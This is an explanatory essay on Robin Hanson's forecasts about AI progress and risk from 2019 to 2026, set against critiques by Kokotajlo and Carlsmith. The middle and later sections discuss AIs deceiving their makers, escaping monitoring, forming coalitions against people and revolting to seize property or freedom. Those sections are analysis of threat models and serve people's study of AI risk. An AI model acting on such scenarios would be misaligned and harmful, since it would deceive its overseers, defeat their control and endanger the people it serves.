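# Robin Hanson on AI progress and AI risk, 2022 to 2026, and how his 2019 forecasts have fared

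## What Hanson forecast in 2019, and why

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who has written about the future of artificial intelligence on his blog, Overcoming Bias, since the 2000s. In late 2008 he debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky there, and the two later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. "Foom" means a scenario in which one small AI project suddenly improves itself until it is more powerful than the rest of the world. In 2019, as in 2008, Hanson thought that Yudkowsky and others gave foom far too high a probability, though he never called it impossible.

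On 5 September 2019, Asya Bergal and Robert Long interviewed Robin Hanson for AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI may arrive and what it may do. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) contains the transcript and the interviewers' summary. The AI achievement on people's minds at the time was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program, which had beaten a top professional at the board game Go in 2016. ChatGPT was still three years away, and few people outside the field had heard of language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text.

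Bergal asked Hanson whether people should put significant effort into reducing the risk from advanced AI. He replied that "probably now isn't the right time." He expected AI to be a big part of the world when it arrives, and so to deserve a fair amount of thought at some point, but he argued that people will know more later and that resources saved now will have grown by then. He compared building up a research field early to asking people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war or social media addiction. He accepted that foom would be a reason to start at once, because people could act only before it happened and nobody can tell when that would be. But he thought foom unlikely, and he had heard few other reasons for starting early.

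One of those few came from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom Hanson had read as arguing that people lose control of agents much smarter than themselves. Hanson answered that economists' research on agents and the people they work for does not find that the problem gets worse as agents get smarter. (Christiano, by Hanson's account, denied having made that argument.)

Hanson did want somebody working on the problem at all times, if only to ask whether the time had come. He said a dozen people could be fine, and perhaps a hundred if the work also advanced neighbouring subjects such as decision theory. It bothered him more that so many of the people who think seriously about the future had settled on this single scenario. His book *The Age of Em* describes a different one, a world run by brain emulations, or "ems", which are computer copies of particular human brains.

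### Where "at least a century" comes from

Hanson's advice to wait was based largely on when he expected human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly everything people do, at least as well and as cheaply. Looking back on the interview two months later, Bergal (2019) attributed much of Hanson's disagreement with people who worry about AI risk to his belief that such AI was far off.

In their summary, Bergal and Long wrote that Hanson thinks AI is probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. This is a fair reading of his view, although he did not say it in the interview. Long reminded him of an estimate he had published in 2012, "at least a century", and asked whether it was still roughly his timeline. Hanson gave no date, but said that the median or mean could well be long, and turned to the chance of an early surprise. Two centuries came up only as an example. When Bergal later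 spoke of "your estimate of at least a century", he defended the reasoning behind it and did not correct her. In a 2017 post, *An Outside View of AI Control*, which Arjun Panickssery reprints in the online anthology *Our Future*, Hanson had also written that AI without ems was several centuries away.

That number comes from *AI Progress Estimate* (Hanson 2012). Hanson had worked as an AI researcher at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993, and he guessed that in the twenty years since, his area had come 5 to 10 percent of the way to human-level ability. At a conference on probability in AI, he asked a few others with twenty years in the field, and they roughly agreed and saw no acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, of which 180 to 380 remained. Hanson rounded this down to "at least a century" and added that it could be a great many centuries. He called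 the calculation an outside view, meaning a forecast based on how similar cases have gone instead of on the details of the case at hand.

He kept asking experts until 2017. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers. Some appear below, with the number of years that would remain if the pace stayed the same (20 divided by the share covered, minus the 20 years already passed).

| Researcher, year of answer | Subfield | Share of the distance covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
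|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | 0 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10%, faster in the last five years | 180 |
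| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

When AI researchers simply name a date for human-level AI, they tend to give a much earlier one than their estimates of past progress imply. Grace (2015) had already pointed out this mismatch in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* Experts expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years, yet reported that most subfields had covered only a tenth or less of the distance in the last twenty. In the interview, Hanson granted that researchers usually say 40 or 50 years, and gave two reasons for not believing them. First, their answers are inconsistent, since they give dates roughly twice as distant when asked when most people will lose their jobs. Second, according to construal-level theory, a psychological account of how people think differently about abstract and concrete things, people asked about AI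 in general reason from simple theories and neglect messy details. A researcher who has worked on the same hard problems for twenty years knows which ones are still unsolved, and Hanson thought that knowledge was a better basis for projection. He added that past experience is a guide only as long as the problems, tools and incentives stay similar.

Hanson surveyed about fifteen people he happened to meet. In AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, Bergal applied Hanson's method to his sample and got a median of 372 years from 2020 until human-level AI (HLAI). She then applied it to 107 answers from a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers and got 36 years, the same as respondents had given when asked directly for a date. Hanson replied in February 2020 that he had only asked people with at least twenty years in their field. Applying the same restriction to the 2016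 survey raised the estimate to 142 years, but left only eight respondents. Two thirds of all respondents to that survey said progress was speeding up.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that progress will not accelerate, so that each tenth of the way to the target takes as long as the one before. If ability instead doubles every two years, it goes from a tenth of the target to all of it in less than seven years, however long the first tenth took. The method also treats progress in each subfield as separate, so the median subfield would be a poor guide if one technique advanced many of them together.

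### Lumpiness and the chance of a surprise

Even if the average date for AI's arrival is distant, it could still arrive early, and Hanson thought this possibility mattered most for deciding whether to act. His answer depended on how lumpy progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large jumps instead of many small steps.

Hanson illustrated this with an example in which the average wait for human-level AI is 200 years, whether or not progress is lumpy. If progress is as lumpy as possible and depends on one discovery, the chance is 1 in 200 each year, and 1 − (199/200)^5, or about 2.5 percent, within five years. Hanson agreed that even a half-percent chance in the coming year would justify doing something. If progress is instead the sum of countless small steps, the wait might be between 180 and 220 years, and the chance within five years is close to zero.

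Several kinds of evidence persuaded Hanson that reality is nearer the second case. Most studies of innovation find that the bulk of its value comes from many small improvements. He recalled a record of the best locomotive available at each date since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps make up only a small part of the total gain. His most exact measure was citations. In a March 2018 post, he cited a review in *Science* reporting that citations follow nearly the same distribution in most disciplines, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. If machine learning advanced in unusually large lumps, he reasoned, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of citations, and he did not expect to find that. He acknowledged that citations might depend on how an advance ranks within its field and not on how big it is. Every field would then show the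 same pattern however lumpy its progress was, and citations would not be evidence against lumpiness in machine learning, but he thought this unlikely.

Yudkowsky had pressed Hanson on the obvious counterexample, AlphaGo. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human knowledge of Go and played better than earlier versions. Hanson replied that one big earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed. In the interview he called AlphaGo a lump, but no larger than others in seventy years of computing.

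Hanson held that human brains differ only modestly from those of chimpanzees, and that a few small improvements let people accumulate culture. In a comment below the transcript, a reader raised the harder problem that, if this is true, small changes in brain design produced an enormous jump in power, and gradual progress in AI might cross a similar threshold without much notice.

Smooth progress narrows the range of likely dates around the expected one, but it doesn't determine the expected date. Hanson's near-zero chance of an early surprise therefore depends on both steady progress and a long way to go. For the second, he relied on experienced researchers' sense of the distance, saying, "We can roughly guess that we're not almost there."

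### Seven further claims

Besides the date, Hanson made or relied on a number of claims in the interview that later events can bear on.

1. The current boom resembles earlier ones. Hanson counted booms of interest in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, and said that in each of them people pointed mainly to impressive demonstrations. He had held this view for some time: the website TechSpot had reprinted a post of his under the title *This AI boom will also bust*.
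2. Intelligence consists of many partly general tools. In industry and education, he argued, most of the value lies in a mass of specific tools and little of it in the most general ones, and he saw no reason why minds should be different. On this view nobody will find a simple core of intelligence that unlocks the rest.
3. Architecture, the overall design of an AI system, matters little. As a researcher he had seen papers credit their results to a design when, in his judgment, the hard work of getting details right explained most of the performance.
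4. Computing power alone is not enough. By his reckoning computers had long since passed the raw power of a cockroach's brain, and more recently a mouse's, and still could not do what those animals do.
5. Problems will show themselves on a small scale first. Engineers learned about car safety from actual crashes, each of them local. Hanson was "mostly skeptical" that AI would bring big problems which people must solve before seeing any sign of them.
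6. Early alarm will make people discount later warnings. Enthusiasts have announced the age of space colonies for fifty years, so few will listen when it really comes. He blamed this less on a hundred cautious experts than on a hundred thousand fans.
7. Job automation had changed little in 20 years. This came from his own research with Keller Scholl on O*NET, a database of American occupations that includes ratings of how automated each job is, on a scale from one to five. Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, used 1,505 such reports on 832 kinds of job from 1999 to 2019. Average automation had not changed significantly, and jobs that became more automated did not on average lose pay or workers. Hanson, in *Automation*, a blog post on the results, admitted that raters' standards might have drifted, in which case automation could have increased greatly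 without showing up.

Some of these claims are easier to check than others. The seventh is a measurement that researchers can repeat with newer data. The second is closer to a general view of what minds are like, and researchers can test it only indirectly, through claims such as the third and fourth.

### What would have changed his mind

Long and Bergal asked Hanson what evidence could change his mind. He said the most obvious would be single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. He suggested having people build systems with different architectures and different amounts of effort, then measuring how much the architecture contributes. In his view, a 10 percent difference would be useful but would not affect when human-level AI arrives, whereas a factor of 10 or 100 would, because one team could then leap ahead of everyone else. In the 2018 post he had named two more signs,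 a second big lump of progress soon after AlphaGo Zero and unusually lumpy citations in machine learning. A major design difference between human and other primate brains would also have counted as evidence.

His second kind of evidence was a break from past trends in the automation data, either in the level of automation or in which job features predict it. He set no threshold for either. He also noted that such a break would help people decide when to prepare for effects on jobs and investment, but would be little help in deciding whether to start work on AI risk decades ahead.

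The third was the judgment of experienced researchers. Hanson said he would be "very surprised" to hear anyone with broad experience of AI claim that the field was almost there. He proposed a tracking system in which experts would list which problems machines could and could not yet handle, so that people would know when to build up a field.

Toward the end, Bergal described research, including Christiano's, that assumes human-level AI will look much like existing systems and tries to make such systems safe. Hanson had no objection to this work for anyone who thought those methods were likely to produce human-level AI within 20 years, and asked only how likely that was. In his example, a steady 1-in-200 chance each year comes to about 9.5 percent over 20 years, but if progress is smooth, the chance is again close to zero.

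## 2022 to spring 2023: the case for waiting and against slowing AI

Between May 2022 and March 2023, Hanson restated his views on AI risk in three blog posts. The first two came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the third came about three months after. As in the 2019 interview, he advised saving resources and working on controlling AI once control problems take a concrete form. He supported this advice with new arguments, and in 2023 he added reasons why developers should not slow down in the meantime.

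### Two posts from before ChatGPT

After years of not writing about foom, Hanson (2022) returned to it on 6 May in *Foom Update*, because some people had urged him to reconsider it in light of recent AI systems. He granted that the new systems did impressively well on a wide range of tasks, with fairly simple designs and very large datasets. But he saw little resemblance to foom, in which a system would rewrite itself within days or weeks and end up with different values. The new systems did almost nothing to examine or improve themselves, and their values were simple and separate from the rest of the system. The best systems were also not much better than the second and third best. Hanson called all this weak evidence because he still thought advanced AI was a long way off.

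In 2019, Hanson had said that a large enough effect of architecture would change his mind. In the post, he wrote that the new systems suggested "a substantial influence of architecture on system performance", though not obviously more than in earlier AI. He gave no measurement, so it is hard to tell how much his view had changed.

The next month, Hanson published *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). He wrote that the discussion of AI risk had grown without him, and asked readers to show him what he was missing. He first described the future he would expect if AI develops like earlier broad technologies such as energy or transport. In that future, many suppliers compete, offering systems of similar ability at similar prices. Abilities grow gradually, and no faster than customers can put them to use. Each system is about as specialised as a human worker, and AI displaces people slowly, task by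 task. Hanson put AI's share of the economy at under 5 percent, and thought people had only vague ideas of what AI would look like with a much larger share.

In this future, AIs would help and harm people mostly through the roles they took over, such as employer, supplier or soldier. Competition limits such harm today, because workers can change employers and every army faces other armies. Hanson saw no reason for competition to stop working, since a clever AI would have clever rivals and people would have AI advisers. He added that firms and governments are already far more intelligent than any individual, and that people do not seem much worse off for it.

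He then turned to loss of control. If an AI that schedules a taxi firm's cars stops sending them to waiting passengers, the firm will quickly notice and replace it. But an AI that runs the whole firm, or an army, could do substantial damage before its owners cut off its supplies. Hanson compared this to a coup, in which managers or officers stop answering to those they serve. He thought that societies know this danger well and that their usual safeguards mostly suffice. He also thought a coup mainly threatens the organisation where it happens, so people needn't worry much about other people's firms. Where bystanders can get hurt, as with cars, planes and nuclear power plants, he would rely on liability insurance.

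An insurer can pay for a car crash, but a rogue army could cause more damage than any insurer can cover, and might leave nobody able to collect. The claim that coups stay local also assumes that they happen one at a time, in organisations that are small compared with the world.

Hanson's main question was for people who reject foom but still want early work on AI risk. If AI progress is no lumpier than progress in other technologies, he asked, why is it especially valuable to design controls now? He considered one possible answer, that AI might speed up change until culture and institutions drift out of a safe range. But he thought people with this worry should try to slow change in general, since the same worry could apply to immigration, social media or genetic engineering.

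### Takeover without foom

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied in an online discussion of the post. Many people who expect smooth progress, including Paul Christiano, still fear that AIs will take over, and Kokotajlo wanted Hanson to say which of their premises was wrong. In Kokotajlo's own scenario, chatbots become agents that can plan strategically as they grow, and by around 2027 they surpass people at persuasion and programming. They gain influence slowly at first, then quickly as they speed up research. Some coalition of AIs has firm control of the future well before progress reaches its fastest stage, around 2030.

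This scenario only requires AIs to side with each other against people, without any one of them outgrowing the rest of the world. Kokotajlo argued that they might do so because they would probably coordinate better than people, and many might be copies of one model and share its values. Even AIs with different goals, he argued, could gain more from each other than from people, whose power would be shrinking, much as European states divided up much of the world between them despite fighting one another for centuries.

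Hanson answered that he could believe AIs would become powerful, but not that they would naturally form a coalition against people. Kokotajlo had mentioned how humans ganged up on horses. Hanson objected that horses had not built humans, and that humans had not started out in a horse society, each serving a particular horse.

Kokotajlo then imagined an island, Atlantis, whose people begin hiring European workers and buying European machines in 1500, but forbid themselves to learn how the machines work. By 1800 the newcomers outnumber them a hundred to one and run almost the whole economy. Kokotajlo thought it implausible that the islanders would be safe because the newcomers had all come as servants or trading partners.

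Much therefore depends on whether the rules that competing AIs make among themselves would also protect people. Hanson gave some reasons to think they would in his 2017 post on AI control, which *Our Future* reprints. He argued that advanced software would need law and property rights to keep other software in check, and that a law that stops software from stealing from software may also stop it from stealing from people. He claimed only that this would protect people modestly in the short run. Kokotajlo's colonial examples suggest otherwise, since the rules European states kept among themselves often did little to protect the peoples they colonised.

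### Dates, odds and warning signs

Hanson discussed AI timelines with the host Gus Docker in the Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a podcast episode released on 24 November, six days before ChatGPT. He thought the AI boom of the 2010s was near its end, or at least past its peak. His proposed milestone was computers and software earning as much income as human workers. He had projected past trends and estimated that this would take "several centuries". When Docker asked whether that was his best guess, Hanson said it was the prediction if nothing else happened first, such as brain emulations arriving, civilisation collapsing, or computer progress breaking from its trend. He thought the probability of rapid AI progress was higher than the one in a thousand he gave to UFOs being alien craft, but he wasn't sure how much higher.

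He also said that if a break were approaching, investors would bid up the firms, computers and skills that stood to gain, and customers would pay for the new systems. He judged that technology shares had moved less in the previous ten years than in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. He had bet his colleague Alex Tabarrok that products like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would bring in less than a billion dollars over about ten years.

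Docker gave an existing example of a possible warning sign. A program told to run far in a video game may run in circles instead, because that satisfies the rules. Hanson compared this to computer security, where firms protect games lightly and banks heavily because the stakes differ. He argued that a failure in a game therefore reveals little about banking, and he was looking for cases of AI getting out of control in applications where much could go wrong. Docker worried that by then it might be too late. Hanson replied that nobody could have known that cars needed brakes before having some idea of what cars would be like. His reply explains why early work is hard, but not how much time people would have between the first serious failure and one they could not undo.

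In March 2023, Richard Hanania (2023) asked Hanson in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* how likely it was that Yudkowsky was "completely right" and that everyone would die in the near future. Hanson said less than 1 percent, and did not choose a lower figure when Hanania suggested 0.1 percent. His answer covers only that scenario, not other ways AI could go badly. He was even more confident that, if there was a big problem, it was too early to work on it.

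In *Debate: Artificial Intelligence Should Be Regulated*, an exchange with the journalist Ronald Bailey in the May 2023 issue of *Reason*, Hanson wrote that human-level AI was "probably many decades" away. That phrase comes from a short essay, while his estimate of several centuries was a projection of past trends, so the apparently shorter timeline is poor evidence that he had changed his mind.

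### Growth transitions and control rents

After ChatGPT, Hanson's Twitter feed filled with people who called its makers irresponsible and wanted governments to slow AI. He responded on 3 March 2023 with *AI Risk, Again*, which is also in *Our Future*. He began by predicting that, if past trends continue, the world economy will enter a growth transition, a change to a much shorter doubling time, sometime "in the next few centuries". The economy now doubles about every 15 years, or grows about 4.7 percent a year. After a transition lasting roughly a decade, it might double every few months. Doubling every three months would mean growing sixteenfold each year. Another transition, to something faster still, might follow within a year or two.

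Hanson thought AI, either as ems or as something more alien, was the most likely cause of another jump in economic growth like those that came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He noted that a fully automated factory could already produce output worth as much as itself within a few months, so the main limit on growth is the need for human workers.

Under this prediction, growth spreads more widely than it does in foom. Hanson argued that in the earlier transitions, large parts of the world sped up together, and no tiny part suddenly wiped out the rest. A decade would also give developers plenty of time to find faults in their systems through ordinary testing.

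Three earlier cases give little basis for predicting the length of a fourth, and not all of them are reassuring. Modern humans began as a small population in Africa, and every other human species has died out. Hanson pointed out in the 2017 post that wars and revolutions may become more frequent as the economy speeds up. If their number per doubling stayed the same, an economy that doubled every three months would have 60 times as many per year as today's. He wrote that people who did not speed up with the economy would need faster allies to protect them.

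*AI Risk, Again* also contains a way to estimate how bad imperfect control of AI would be. Leaders of organisations take control rents, gains they keep because owners, customers and citizens cannot fully control them. By Hanson's account, these rents are higher in charities and publicly listed companies than in privately held firms. People who are culturally distant from their leaders, such as the poor, usually lose more to these rents. Competition keeps the rents tolerable. AIs would be more culturally distant from people than human leaders are, as well as faster and more competent, so Hanson thought rents might rise. Even two or four times the present level seemed tolerable to him, because people would still have "a rich and growing future."

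He gave no figure for today's rents, though his conclusion depends on their size. If they take 10 percent of what organisations produce, a fourfold rise would leave people with 60 percent instead of 90, a loss that an economy doubling every few months would make up in less than one doubling. If they take 25 percent, a fourfold rise would leave people with nothing. People also benefit from growth only while they keep their property, so the estimate assumes that AIs take only a share and do not seize everything.

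Hanson supported the estimate with the economic research he had cited in 2019 on whether smarter agents are harder to control. He told Hanania that most people would rather hire a smart butler than a stupid one, even though the smart one could trick them better. In the March post he wrote only that the literature "doesn't yet show" a problem. He was right to be cautious, because economists have mostly studied human agents, whom courts can punish and rivals can replace. Hanson also told Hanania that it matters more whether AIs obey the law than whether they share people's values, just as someone retiring abroad should first ask whether the locals respect property rights.

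These arguments answer Kokotajlo only in part. They give a reason to expect that people could live with AIs that serve them imperfectly, and that a few runaway ventures would do limited harm. In the *Reason* essay, Hanson also considered an AI that deceives its maker and escapes without foom. He again compared this to a military coup, which is bad for one nation but not especially bad for the others, and suggested that firms could use other AIs to keep watch. Kokotajlo, however, worried that many AIs might turn against people together, perhaps because they are copies of the same model. Those failures would not stay local, and the AIs keeping watch might join in. In 2022 Hanson called it implausible that AIs would merge into one system, and he rejected the idea again in 2026, in *This Time Is Always Different*. But AIs can form a coalition without merging, as Kokotajlo's warring colonial powers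 did.

### What foom would need

In *AI Risk, Again*, Hanson split the foom scenario into separate conditions to show how many things would have to go wrong at once. The right-hand column below covers whether a gradual takeover of the kind Kokotajlo described would also require each condition.

| Condition for foom | Does a gradual takeover need it? |
|---|---|
| One small venture finds a single, extremely powerful innovation | No. Many developers could reach dangerous abilities in small steps |
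| It keeps others from using the innovation while it grows | No, if AIs from several developers cooperate |
| Its AI becomes far smarter than people in nearly all important areas | Perhaps not in all, if the AIs are strong in areas that bring power |
| The AI can manage its own enormous internal organisation | No, but separate AIs must be able to coordinate |
| It is a full agent with its own plans and goals, not a tool | Yes, or it must at least behave like one |
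| Its goals, well aligned before, become almost unrelated to its owners' | In part. The goals must conflict with people's enough to make seizing control worthwhile |
| Testing and monitoring fail to notice this or to stop it | Yes, though slower progress gives people more chances |

Each added condition makes the whole scenario less likely. If the seven were independent and each had an even chance, the chance of all seven holding would be about 0.8 percent. Hanson did not make this calculation, and the conditions are not independent, since an AI far smarter than people would also be better at organising itself and at misleading its testers. More importantly, a gradual takeover does not require the single innovation or the monopoly on it, which Hanson considered the least like anything in history. It requires AIs to cooperate with each other instead.

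Hanson doubted that a system could hide its intentions from its owners. He asked Hanania where all the code would be if software that schedules taxis were secretly planning to take over the world, and how its programmers could not know about it. This argument fits ordinary software better than language models, because a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training, and nobody can read its plans from them as a programmer reads code.

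He did not consider ChatGPT a step toward foom. In the March post, he wrote that the new chatbots were "especially unlike the systems of concern here", meaning self-improving, very broadly able agents with hidden intentions. He therefore thought it was an odd time to complain that AI might have killed everyone. He was describing the chatbots of early 2023, not forecasting what developers would build from them. He told Hanania that ChatGPT was "just not close" to doing most of what a human mind can do, though he granted that AI was getting closer.

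On 7 March, Hanson added a note to the post. He reported that some people say models that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) will match or surpass human performance, given enough data and computing power. This could include many kinds of behaviour if some of the tokens stand for actions. Hanson neither endorsed nor rejected this view, so he left open whether language models could lead to human-level AI, which he had placed at least a century away. He wrote only that such performance would not be enough for foom, because the system would also have to be very good at designing and testing new architectures, and even then foom would not be guaranteed.

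### The case against slowing AI

Hanson thought that many worriers reasoned as in Pascal's wager, where even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite one. By that logic, a small risk of extinction would justify large cuts in AI progress. He objected in *AI Risk, Again* that this assumes slowing progress would only delay it, and he feared that progress is more fragile than that. In his view, regulation inspired by nightmare scenarios had kept nuclear power from most of its potential for seventy years, and vague fears had mostly stopped other promising technologies. He also thought a slowdown might require a lot of central control. He did not believe that the world would be better off if earlier generations had held back technology to prepare for problems they could not yet see.

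Hanson told Hanania that more money for safety research would cost little compared with the size of the world economy, whereas slowing AI would have big consequences. He had been warier of safety research on the Future of Life Institute podcast, or at least of the talk around it. He thought constant discussion of danger could sap enthusiasm, draw people away from other work on the future and build support for regulation, and that this might be the bigger downside.

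On 22 March 2023, the same institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 27,000 people had signed it by May, according to Reason's *Is It Time To Hit 'Pause' on Artificial Intelligence Research?* (2023). That article, a preview of a debate on the letter, quoted a recent post in which Hanson wrote that people have always feared change and would probably have voted against most past changes if they had understood them. In the debate, which Reason released as *Jaan Tallinn and Robin Hanson* (2023), Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, argued for a pause and Hanson argued against it.

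The signatories had asked for less than Hanson's arguments suggest. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said the pause would affect only a very small number of developers and would not stop other AI research or the use of existing systems. Six months of such a limited pause would hardly do to AI what seventy years of regulation had done to nuclear power, so the comparison holds only if short pauses tend to become permanent.

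Hanson made that argument explicitly in *This Time Is Always Different*, three years later. He knew of no committee that had delayed a big change until it seemed good and then allowed it. Such committees had typically blocked change indefinitely, and the powers needed for a global pause seemed to him "scary huge." He added that people learn about AI mostly by using it, so they would learn little during a pause.

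His point about learning has less force against the 2023 letter, since researchers could have kept studying GPT-4 during the six-month pause. At least one earlier research pause also ended. In 1974 biologists agreed to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, and they resumed them under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar, California, the following year. But the biologists imposed that pause on themselves, in a small field with little money at stake, so it is weak evidence about what a government or an international body would do with the power to stop AI.

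## Spring 2023 to late 2026: fear of different minds, and later views on AI's pace

On 14 April 2023, three weeks after the open letter, Hanson published *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* in the online magazine Quillette. He still expected many competing suppliers, whose failures would mostly hurt themselves, but he now also asked why so many people found AI frightening. Part of his answer was "othering", or treating a group as alien and threatening because it differs from one's own. He wrote that most people say they disapprove of othering humans, and even animals, yet othering AIs was becoming respectable. He blamed this partly on prejudice against "a metal mind" and partly on fear of change, which grows when people know little about what is coming. An earlier form of this idea appears in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, where he said that people are overconfident about things that are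 abstract and far away.

As an economist, Hanson described othering as a strategy in which a group closes ranks and refuses to trade or negotiate with outsiders when it expects a conflict or sees a chance to dominate. He thought the last few centuries showed that people usually do better by drawing former enemies into trade.

### Jobs and revolts

Hanson did not attribute every fear of AI to othering. He thought a sudden move to an economy run by AIs was "likely enough to be worth considering", though perhaps not the most likely outcome. He divided the world into the AIs, the owners of AIs and of what AIs need (such as hardware, energy and land), and everyone else. As AIs improve, the first two groups should grow richer relative to the third, which includes almost everyone alive today. If the change came suddenly, most people would lose their ability to earn a living, and without enough charity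 they might starve.

His remedy was "robots-took-most-jobs insurance", a policy that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of AI-related assets if AI suddenly took most jobs. He preferred this to a basic income funded by taxes on local AI activity, because the new economy might be concentrated in a few places. The insurance would help only people who had it before the change, and only if the owners of the assets still honoured their contracts.

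Hanson then considered two kinds of AI revolt. In the milder one, AIs free themselves but take nothing else. Because AIs are easy to copy, he expected competition to hold their wages close to the cost of running them, so owning an AI would be worth little more than hiring one. Freeing AIs that might resent slavery would therefore cost little, and he thought the main danger was that people would refuse to do it out of fear. By the same reasoning, anyone competing with AIs for the same work would earn no more than an AI's running costs. People would have to live on what they own, which makes the security of their property more important.

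In what Hanson called a "grabbier" revolt, a coalition of AIs and their allies takes everything else too, and most people are killed or starve. He accepted that this could happen, but argued that any coalition with enough force might try it, with or without AI. Today's workers, for example, could kill the retired and take their savings. He thought the threat of punishment and social disapproval deters them more than kindness does. They also have to fear that a first grab would make later ones easier, and that they might be the next victims.

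The example of retirees is weaker than it looks. Workers gain from a rule that protects old people's property because nearly all of them expect to grow old, but no AI expects to become human. AIs would still have reason to fear a second grab, but only if they thought the next coalition might leave them out.

Hanson polled his 77,000 Twitter followers, and most of those who answered feared foom most. Hanson put its probability at "much less than one percent".

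### The argument from descent

Another fear is that, even without violence, AIs might slowly become richer than people, because they are more patient or productive, or because they collect control rents, which economists call "agency rents". People might then no longer run civilisation. Hanson wrote in the Quillette essay that many critics find this unacceptable even if the AIs earn their position under the rules that people now apply to each other. In May 2023 he concentrated on this objection.

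Hanson had been talking to many people who disagreed with him. *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, on his university website, lists five conversations about AI risk dated between 3 and 10 May, including ones with Katja Grace, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. On 11 May he published *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, which opens with a YouGov survey in which 46 percent of 20,810 American adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. He came to believe that one factor best explained why opinions differ so much: "some of us 'other' the AIs more." The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes this line in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), the most detailed critique of the argument.

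Put together from the Quillette essay, Hanson's posts and Carlsmith's account of them, the argument has four steps.

1. People build AIs, train them on human culture and shape them to fill human roles. AIs will therefore inherit a great deal from people, including humour, love, stories, markets and law. That makes them descendants, or "mind children", although they share no genes with anyone.
2. Human descendants will also come to have values unlike those of people today. Values have changed greatly in the past, and Hanson thinks that competition, chance and economic change did more to cause this than careful thought did. The same forces would go on working in a world without AI.
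3. Someone who accepts strange human descendants but dreads strange AI ones must therefore be objecting to something other than the loss of present values. Hanson thinks it is fear of minds unlike one's own. Someone who dreads both is afraid of change in general, and AI is not the basic problem.
4. Neither fear is a good enough reason to keep AIs under permanent control.

*To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI*, from 25 May, supports the second step with a thought experiment. Hanson asked readers to imagine the future if people somehow prevented, forever, any AI that might take control. Six days earlier, in *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, he had written that most people combine values absorbed from their local culture with a personality that comes from their genes. If culture is one of a person's origins, it is also an origin of an AI trained on that culture.

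Hanson also argued that natural selection favours creatures who favour their descendants, even very different ones. His readers objected that selection works on genes. One imagined animals that adopt infants at random from the whole population. They would have more "descendants" than their neighbours, but the habit would not spread, because the infants would not carry the genes behind it. Another pointed out that very few people help make AIs, so most would be asked to accept someone else's creations as their own heirs.

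The third step is also in some tension with what Hanson wrote about ems in Quillette. He suggested that ems may long remain cheaper than other AI for many important tasks, and that this should calm people who, like him, see ems as "far more 'human'" than other kinds of AI. If a successor's resemblance to people is reassuring, a successor unlike them gives some reason for concern, though how much is an open question.

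### Carlsmith's critique

Carlsmith agrees with Hanson that worry about AI is worry about an uncontrolled "other", that people have often mistaken difference for danger, and that attempts to control the future can go badly wrong. But he denies that all fear of difference is prejudice. If Bob likes to murder people and most others do not, it is reasonable to fear what Bob would do with power. He also thinks Hanson misjudges Yudkowsky and other leading worriers, since they don't care whether a mind is made of silicon and are generally willing to care about the welfare of AIs that can feel.

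In Carlsmith's reconstruction, Hanson has to show that AIs are no more likely than future humans to kill people, seize their property, or fill the future with things of no value. Hanson argues that AIs will be shaped to fit human roles, and that law and social pressure will restrain them as they restrain people. Carlsmith finds both claims under-argued, because an AI can do a human job well without sharing human values, and laws that protect people may stop working once AIs hold most of the force.

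Hanson had partly anticipated the first objection. He conceded in Quillette that AIs might behave strangely in unusual situations and deceive people when they could get away with it, but replied that humans do the same, which is why organisations test and monitor them. That reply is adequate while the testers are stronger than what they test, but Carlsmith's second objection concerns what happens when they no longer are.

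Carlsmith is more sympathetic to the claim that human values would drift without AI, though he suspects Hanson exaggerates how much. His main objection is to what Hanson concludes from it. If future people, left alone, would come to care only about making paperclips, then anyone who wants the future to contain something worthwhile would have a reason to influence human descendants as well as AIs. On this view, drift among humans makes the problem bigger and doesn't excuse drift among AIs.

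Hanson answers such proposals by asking whether people today are glad that the ancient Greeks did not fix the values of later generations. Carlsmith replies that this is a poor test, because nearly everyone is glad to exist with the values they have. Even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that nobody had prevented their existence. He proposes asking instead whether the Greeks themselves would approve if they understood everything that had happened since. Many philosophers would expect Aristotle to be persuaded that slavery is wrong. Hanson can't easily say this, because he thinks reasoning had little to do with how values changed. If he is right, the Greeks might be horrified by the present even after full reflection, and it is hard to see why anyone should follow their example and leave later values unfixed.

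Carlsmith still finds something uncomfortable in controlling what future minds will value. He argues that causing one kind of person to exist instead of another does not brainwash anyone. But he adds that current AI training methods are less like this and raise more serious worries about brainwashing.

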